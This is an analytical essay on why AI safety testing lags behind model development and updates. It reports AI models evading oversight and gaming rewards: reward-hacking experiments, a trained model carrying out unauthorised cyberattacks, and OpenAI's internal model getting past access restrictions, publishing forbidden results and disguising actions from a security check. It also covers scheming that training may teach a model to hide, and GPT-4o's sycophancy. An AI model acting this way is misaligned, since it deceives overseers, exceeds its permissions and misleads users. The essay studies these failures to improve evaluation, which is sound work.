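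Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. Both the access and the review were voluntary. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy it analysed requires independent review of a Risk Report only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company also judges the report to be significantly redacted.

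### Can quick tests stand in for slow ones?

Late results would matter less if developers could predict them with a proxy test, a quick test whose score stands in for something slower or harder to measure. A developer could calibrate one by running the slow trial on a few models and comparing the results with their proxy scores, then use that relationship to estimate the risk from each new model within days.

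Suppose models that score 60, 70 and 80 on a biology quiz raise novices' chances of success in the laboratory by factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A new model that scores 90 should then raise them by a factor of about 1.4. But if the next two models both score 98, their scores won't show whether one is a far better laboratory assistant than the other. Anthropic described roughly this problem in February 2026, when its models were passing most of the quick biology tests.

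The calibration data are also scarce. A developer could test several model generations in one trial, but each would need its own group of participants, and groups of 76 and 77 were already too small for Hong and colleagues. People also get better at using these models, so a relationship measured with novices in 2025 may understate what novices can do in 2027. In the one large trial available, success rates were lower than the quick evidence suggested. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The observed rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them.

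Staff surveys are even quicker but less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

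Proxies are more convincing when the test closely resembles the harm. A model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has done most of what an attacker would need it to do, so a fast automated test for cyberattacks may be nearly as informative as a slow one. Answering questions about viruses is weaker evidence because it involves no laboratory work, but a shorter biology trial could measure early milestones. Hong and colleagues saw differences in partial progress that the final success rates did not show, and participants with language models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

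A developer can also use a quick proxy test only to decide when to add safeguards. If the score is high, the developer adds them at once and relaxes them only if a slow trial later finds less danger than feared. The quick test then has to be good at detecting dangerous models, but some false alarms are acceptable. Using the same test to justify removing a safeguard is much less safe.

### Can an old result cover a new model?

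Developers often rely on a different shortcut and use one model's result to set a bound on what other models can do. This works well when the other models are less capable. If Claude Opus 4.6 cannot do something dangerous, a weaker model probably can't either. Anthropic's February report covered its weaker models this way.

Extending a result to newer, stronger models is harder. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that its conclusion of very low risk also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also meant its evaluation of GPT-5 to help judge "near-future models".

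For an upward bound to hold, the older model must have been well short of dangerous. If h is its measured time horizon, H is the horizon at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and D is the doubling time, then the result covers later models for about:

D × log₂(H / h) days

Suppose the danger starts at 64 hours and evaluators measured 16. The margin is two doublings, which lasts 244 days if the doubling time D is 122 days and 178 days if D is 89. If the result takes 113 days to be published, as METR's August review did, 131 or 65 days of that margin remain. If evaluators measured 32 hours instead, the margin is one doubling. At the slower pace, nine days remain at publication, and at the faster pace, the margin runs out 24 days before publication.

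These figures depend on steady growth. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration in Anthropic's progress at 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If progress is accelerating, a developer that extrapolates from the pace of its older models will overestimate how much time it has. Hong and colleagues warn against using their own trial this way, writing that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using mid-2025 models with simple chat tools.

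Bounds also work better for what a model can do than for what it tends to do. A weaker model with unusual training can behave worse than a stronger one, so a less capable model isn't always safer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, even a recent, careful result for the previous model could be badly wrong for the next one.

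## Can risk appear partway through training or internal use?

A test result can go out of date within a single training run. Between two checkpoints, a model may learn to finish a long task that it almost always failed before, or develop a habit of cheating. Sometimes nobody notices these changes until the developer's staff start using the model for real work.

### How steady improvement becomes a sudden jump

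Suppose breaking into a network takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^50.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% still nearly always fails at a multi-step task. With a further, smaller gain from 95% to 99%, it usually succeeds.

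This makes safety thresholds hard to set. The hypothetical developer set its threshold at a score of 50 and its unacceptable level at 60. If all its tasks were like this one, a model would score 50 by getting 98.6% of steps right and 60 by getting 99.0% right. An improvement of less than half a percentage point in reliability per step would therefore take the model across the ten-point safety margin.

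In real tasks, a model can often notice a mistake and try again, which can make the jump larger. The model that gets 95% of steps right finishes the task 8% of the time. If it learns to notice every failed step and retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step fails 0.25% of the time and the model finishes 88% of the time. Evaluators who measured only its first try at each step would see no change.

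A single weak spot has a similar effect. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model gets each of 49 steps right 99% of the time but always fails the other one. It never completes the task. Once it learns that step as well as the rest, it completes the task 61% of the time, although its average score per step has only risen from 97% to 99%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better.

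Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an illusion caused by the choice of metric. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one, just as the 50-step task gives no credit for 49 correct steps. According to the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, the underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve smoothly and predictably.

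Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this objection. They scored three text-generation tasks with every metric the benchmark offered, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared with each one. All-or-nothing scoring therefore cannot fully explain the jump, though they checked only three tasks.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) objected that some smooth measures can improve while a model is still guessing. For example, a model might give a 1% probability to each of the answers A, B, C and D, and 96% to text that isn't an answer. Later in training, it learns to reply with one of the four letters and gives each 25%. The probability of the correct answer has risen 25-fold, but the model still can't tell which answer is correct. Du and colleagues want metrics that show whether a model can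 distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they found that jumps remained under continuous metrics of this kind.

They tied the jumps to pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that an ability emerges when the loss falls to a certain threshold. Engineers record the loss continuously, so a developer that knew the threshold for a dangerous skill would have a good early warning. But the developer can only learn the threshold from a model that has already passed it. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training.

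The mirage argument helps forecasters, who can extrapolate a smooth measure if they have one. It is less reassuring for a company that runs a network, because an attacker who completes all 50 steps does the same damage whether or not some other metric rose smoothly. Forecasters also have to know which skill to measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, concludes that emergent abilities are difficult to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models.

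### Predictable averages and less predictable parts

Many capabilities follow predictable curves, especially when developers average over many tests. Anthropic tracks its models on a general capability index. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes the Opus models as on the line Anthropic had extrapolated and the Mythos models as several months ahead of it. Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress.

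Model 2's results look different on CoBench, which asks a model to find the causes of internal problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so half a year of steady index readings would do little to reassure someone concerned mainly about automated research. The scores somewhat overstate Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give it a broad set of skills.

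An average across many skills can hide a jump in one of them. If an index covers 50 skills and a model's score on one rises from 0% to 61%, the index rises by only 1.2 points. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

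thezvi shares Anthropic's concern about sudden change with scale and suggests how it could happen to a model's behaviour. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to try a forbidden tactic until the tactic is likely to work. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly, well after it gained the ability. This is speculative, but if it is right, even a perfect forecast of capability would not reveal when behaviour will change.

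### Safety can rise and fall between stages

Capability mostly goes up during training, but safety can go up or down. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer publishes copies from each stage of training. The researchers gave each checkpoint two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another AI model judge whether the answers gave real help.

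| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct version, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct version, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think version, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think version, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training made both versions much safer than the base model. But on AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as it had two stages earlier. The middle stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench, but the Instruct version's rate stayed above its earlier low. A developer that relied on the early checkpoint's AILuminate result, assuming later stages could only help, would have underestimated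 the final Instruct model's unsafe rate by half.

The team collected one answer per request, so a difference as small as that between 3.0% and 3.9% may be noise. Differences were larger among five variants trained using reinforcement learning with different aims. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the instruction-following variant to 55.7% for a general one, which was worse than the base model. The variants also differed in their training data, so the reward alone may not explain these differences.

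Some swings in a model's behavior during training are regular enough to plan for. Reflection, an AI developer, found in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, while help with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, refusals fell by 4.4% and help with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before, refusals ended about 3.5% above their starting level. A test between the two stages would have made the finished model look safer than it was. Reflection had seen the same pattern in several rounds of training, so it could expect the reversal.

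### When a model learns to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model behavior the developer did not want. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they worry about it mainly because the behavior may spread to other situations.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on that worry. They told models about several ways to cheat, through either prompts or training documents, and then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone had not raised their misalignment score, so the change came during reinforcement learning.

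Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and about 70,000 invented documents (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to cheat, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. Two of the four learned to cheat when only the documents described the tricks.

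Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The worst result came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% and 39% of cases. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, and both scored 10% or less on the other tests. Training without an opportunity to cheat also made this model slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not account for all of the rise. For two larger models, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, contrary to the Anthropic result.

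In several of the team's long runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and then it learned to cheat again more robustly. Evaluators who tested a checkpoint from the collapse would have found little cheating. The team could not explain the pattern and suspect it may be a quirk of their training method. When they penalised a model for drifting far from its starting version, it often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning could miss this kind of cheating.

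Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, came closer to a real training run by training a checkpoint of one of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, but the trained model did so repeatedly to score well, even on targets it had described as real.

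The trained model looked aligned in tests that had no visible grader, and the team found no sign that it had a goal of preserving itself or sabotaging research. The danger is therefore narrower but harder to find with ordinary tests. Anthropic normally tries to remove such environments, so the experiment shows what could happen if many slipped through. A few evidently can slip through. After its models attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe.

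A model can also cause harm before training finishes, since it may already be running code during reinforcement learning. *The Missing Half* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on harmless programming problems while telling them that a file recorded their performance and that they might be abandoned if they did poorly. All the models they tested behaved riskily to some degree, including one with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers counted a prompt as risky if the behaviour appeared even once during training, so the results show that such behaviour can occur but not that it is common.

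*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theory paper, summarises several experiments from 2025 in which researchers trained small sets of extra weights. In one, models of several families and sizes became misaligned within a narrow window of training steps. In another, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly training is pushing on the weights. Developers can measure the gradient norm at every step with almost no extra compute, so it could serve as an early warning. It still needs testing in a large training run, where such peaks may have many harmless causes.

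### OpenAI's long-running internal model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes the clearest real case. The company had built an internal model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

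In one case, the model got around restrictions on its outside access and published results that staff had told it to share only within the company. It found a way past the restrictions in about an hour, while earlier models had given up. In another case, it disguised its actions so that an automated security check would not block them.

Greater persistence can cause a jump in risk even if a model's skill doesn't improve. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. Tests designed for the first model can miss what the second will do. Many of OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable actions could add up to something nobody would have approved.

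OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can stop the session. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

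OpenAI gave no catch rates. The replays covered failures it already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new ones. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should start with limited, monitored use. The pause shows that staff could act on what they saw, although they learned of the unauthorised publication only after it had happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the material, but outsiders had already copied the method. This did no harm, though it would have if the model had published something dangerous.

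According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning the problem. A pre-release test by an outside evaluator would not have helped, because the company had not released the model.

### What it takes to test checkpoints

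The obvious response is to test more often during training. Suppose the invented developer's post-training lasts 60 days and it saves a checkpoint every day. The full set of intrusion tasks takes up to 40 hours per checkpoint. Testing all 60 checkpoints one after another would take up to 100 days, so the last results could arrive about 40 days after training ended. The developer could buy more computing power, or it could test every fifth checkpoint, which would take up to 40 hours out of every 120.

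It could also run a quick screen on every checkpoint, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each. This would take at most eight hours, but the results would be too noisy to enforce a ten-point safety margin. A model that can solve half of such tasks would score below 40% or above 60% about a quarter of the time. The screen would be more useful for deciding which checkpoints should get the full test.

Half-trained models are also hard to test. An early checkpoint may contain a lot of knowledge about hacking but be unable to follow instructions or use tools, so it scores badly because of limitations that later training will remove. To test it fairly, evaluators may first have to give it some brief post-training, which takes more time and produces a slightly different model.

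Tests of behaviour can overstate or understate misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that the original grading, which worked well for Claude, marked confused or garbled answers from weaker models as misaligned. They also dropped a test that required the model to decode a simple cipher, because most of their models could not read the question and so scored 0%. A developer that used that test throughout training might first detect misalignment when its model learned to decode the cipher, even if the model had been misaligned earlier.

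Later checkpoints bring the opposite problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early result from Anthropic's August report, quoted by thezvi, the model that the company had trained to cheat did so significantly less on one coding test when the prompt described the test as a check for reward hacking. The same change made no significant difference to the model before that training. If misbehaviour falls from one checkpoint to the next, the model may therefore be behaving better, or it may have become better at spotting tests. Anthropic says that, in its own audits, selecting cases where the model never mentions being tested is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

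Gaps between tests can also delay detection or prevent it. If the developer tests every fifth day's checkpoint, a lasting change can go undetected for five days, plus the 40 hours of testing. A behaviour that appears in only one day's checkpoint has a four-in-five chance of being missed. If evaluators find a problem in the day 15 checkpoint that they did not find on day 10, they can locate the day it began by testing two or three of the saved checkpoints in between. By then, the model has been training with the problem for several days.

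Signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not share, can be a concern even if they appear only temporarily during training. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that these signs might spike during post-training and then disappear, either because training removed the tendency or because the model learned to hide it. Evaluators who see only the final checkpoint may be unable to tell which. Apollo is very uncertain about this and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments. It considers a temporary rise in ordinary misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, a weaker warning.

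Apollo wants outside evaluators to examine checkpoints, training data and how the developer responds to each warning. The response matters because a developer that sees a bad result, adds corrective training and tests again is selecting for models that pass the test. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. The evaluators would need to read large amounts of the models' raw reasoning. Competitors could use that reasoning to copy the models, so Apollo suggests keeping the work on machines the developer controls.

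Apollo, which hopes to carry out such assessments itself, expects that they can run alongside training and so won't delay releases. This is plausible if the aim is to understand a run. But if a result has to arrive in time to stop the run, developers will need either fast tests or a pause in training until the result is ready.

The same choice comes up before internal use. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff start using it widely, and it initially used Model 2 only where controls were better. But thezvi reports that this review is much shorter than the later ones, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. The invented developer would need about two weeks to run four 40-hour rounds of testing on the newest checkpoint, with two days of reading after each, and its staff would have to use the previous model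 in the meantime.

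## What can go wrong when a chat model already in use is updated?

Developers keep changing a chat model after they release it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. An update can improve a model in most respects and still make it behave worse in one that nobody measures. A change for the worse is called a behavioural regression, and developers usually respond with a rollback, which restores the earlier version.

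### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented regression lasted less than a week. OpenAI explained it briefly on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and in much more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right.

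Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch thought this one felt slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the unease of a few people and decided to launch the update.

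The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, OpenAI watched usage and feedback while users posted examples of extravagant praise. ChatGPT had compared one user, who had asked about the Beatles and Wings, to serious thinkers and good philosophers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT update pulled for ‘overly supportive’ behaviour* (2025). By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first. Everyone had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

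About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of its reported responses were worse than flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the model praised hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. Another person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). These are single examples, one of them staged, so they are evidence that the model would respond this way, but not of how often it did.

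OpenAI reacted relatively quickly, with a partial fix about three days after the first users got the update. Faster reporting to executives or directors would have made little difference before the launch, because OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy to report. The only warning was the testers' impression, which the decision-makers already had before the launch.

The problem may also have started earlier. Chief executive Sam Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, and BNN Bloomberg cites a user who noticed a gushing new tone in late March. If they were right, the rollback restored a version that already had a milder form of the problem.

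Afterwards, OpenAI changed its rules so that problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, proposed an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

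### Why users can prefer a worse model

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and they usually find out much later, if ever, that the advice was bad. A model trained on these ratings can therefore raise its score by exploiting raters' quirks without improving its answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy this way.

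Suppose 10,000 people try an update and 5,300 prefer it to the old version, mostly because it is warmer. The update encourages ten of them to stop taking a medicine they need, and eight of those ten are pleased to hear it. Those eight dangerous answers count as successes in the satisfaction score. Even if all ten had objected, the score would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

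In the GPT-4o case, the check also relied on much the same signal as the training. OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, then ran an A/B test whose standard measures include thumbs-up ratings. The model would be likely to do well on that test whether it had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. To tell the two apart, someone has to grade the answers against a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

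### Faults in instructions and servers

A chat model's instructions can also cause regressions, even without new training. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, went wrong in this way at least three times in 2025. On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody made what xAI called an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. After the May incident, it promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

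Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, xAI attributed this to a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 that added outdated instructions to the prompt. The instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok joined in. xAI's staff saw the problem the next morning but didn't disable Grok until 3:13 p.m., so the posts continued for at least three hours after they noticed.

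xAI said that it tests both the language model and the finished chatbot, including its specialised prompt, before releasing changes. The July change came through other code. It is also disputed whether outdated instructions were the whole cause: over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out. In either case, the underlying model was the same before and after, so a test of the model alone could not have found the fault.

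Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, all in the systems that run Claude. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. These servers gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

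Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation and opened an investigation only in late August. For example, suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.03%, while misrouting 16% would raise it to 1.64%, which is much easier to notice. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

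### Regressions in 2026

Claude Code had more faults in the spring of 2026, again without any change to the models' weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to make the tool faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning. On April 16 it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested this instruction internally for several weeks and found no problems. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of tests while investigating complaints.

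| Fault | What changed | Began | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, "white genocide" replies | Instructions | May 14, 2025 | A few hours |
| Grok, antisemitic posts | Instructions | July 7, 2025 | 16 hours, by switching it off |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | Training | April 24, 2025 | 3 days for a partial fix, 5 for a full one |
| Claude Code, length limits | Instructions | April 16, 2026 | 4 days |
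| Claude, stray characters | Servers | August 25, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Software | March 26, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Servers | August 5, 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Default setting | March 4, 2026 | 34 days |

The shortest cases were those that anyone could recognise as wrong. Outages are even easier to recognise, and OpenAI fixed a rise in GPT-6 service errors in about 49 minutes on November 23, 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Глобальний збій у ChatGPT* (2026). A model that gives slightly worse advice on medicines would resemble the cases in the lower half of the table, although it could do more harm than an outage. The table includes only faults that somebody eventually found.

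OpenAI published more information with its updates in 2026. On October 29 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. Luna's score on a set of mental health situations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The standard error for the new version was about one point, so the drop is probably real. Reducing one fault apparently made others worse. But OpenAI published these results on the day of the update. A year earlier, it had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 and published the safety comparison 24 days later, in the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

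### Faults that appear only in long conversations

Most tests score one answer at a time, so they can miss risks that build up over a conversation. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, it has a 4.9% chance of giving at least one in 50 turns. The risk can also grow as the conversation goes on, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. If it agrees a little too readily with a false belief on turn 3, its later replies continue a conversation in which that belief has already been accepted. Grok's instruction to match the tone of a thread worked in a similar way, and OpenAI found that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse.

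Other faults appear only in sessions with a particular history. The Claude Code bug that discarded reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a tester who worked straight through a new session would never have triggered it. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

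OpenAI now tests its models with simulated users that adapt to the model's replies and try to draw out bad answers over a long exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm version of this test, but an online experiment with real users found no increase in bad responses. OpenAI launched the update and said that it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement between the two results.

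This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to let proxy measurements block a launch. However, the online experiment measured harmful responses directly, which is much better evidence than user satisfaction. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in those conversations does not describe normal use. Because serious failures are rare, how reassuring the online result is depends on how many conversations the experiment covered.

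### How many responses does a test need?

Suppose the old version of a model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time and the update doubles this to 0.2%. To detect the difference, the developer grades n responses from each version. The usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The developer therefore needs about 23,500 responses per version, or 47,000 in total, and would expect about 24 harmful responses from the old version and 47 from the new one.

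| Harmful responses, old version | Harmful responses, new version | Responses needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

A small test before launch therefore can't rule out a doubling in the rate of a rare harm. With 1,000 responses per version, the developer would expect one harmful response from the old version and two from the new. In about four in ten such tests, the new version would produce no more harmful responses than the old one.

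The first row of the table suggests a way around this. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handle badly, so failure rates are high and a few hundred prompts can reveal a doubling. But such tests mostly cover kinds of failure that the company already knows about. A set of difficult prompts about weapons would not have shown whether GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

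### What a gradual rollout can catch

A developer can instead give an update to 1% of users, compare them with the rest, and expand in stages. At a service that gives 500 million responses a day, the 1% group receives 23,500 responses in about seven minutes. If the update doubles the rate of harmful responses from 0.1% to 0.2%, it causes 5,000 extra harmful responses a day in that group, compared with 500,000 if everyone has it.

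Grading the responses takes much longer than collecting them. Twenty people who each read one response a minute would need about five working days to get through 47,000. An automated grader is faster, but its mistakes matter when the harm is rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag about 1.1% of the old version's responses and 1.2% of the new version's, and the developer will need about 182,000 responses from each to detect the difference. Responses from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another, so the developer will need even more. Checking the results repeatedly as they come in produces more false alarms.

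Developers need to compare users who have the update with users who don't. Without that comparison, a fault can go unidentified, as Anthropic's misrouting fault did for 24 days. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, about the share that a cautious first stage of a rollout would cover. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but it had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. If it had recorded which server handled each answer and graded a sample from each group, the difference would have been much easier to see.

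A slower rollout might not have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its April 2025 update was sycophantic. The company had already tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Keeping it at 1% of users for another week would have produced more thumbs-up ratings and perhaps a hundredth of the public complaints that alerted staff. OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy to find the problem sooner. A slower rollout would still have been worthwhile because it would have protected the other 99% of users in the meantime.

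The first group also has to get the same model as everyone else. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's main chat in October 2026, paying users got it a day before free users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. But paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so the first day provided little evidence about how Luna would behave. A single day is also too short to see how people's conversations change over weeks.

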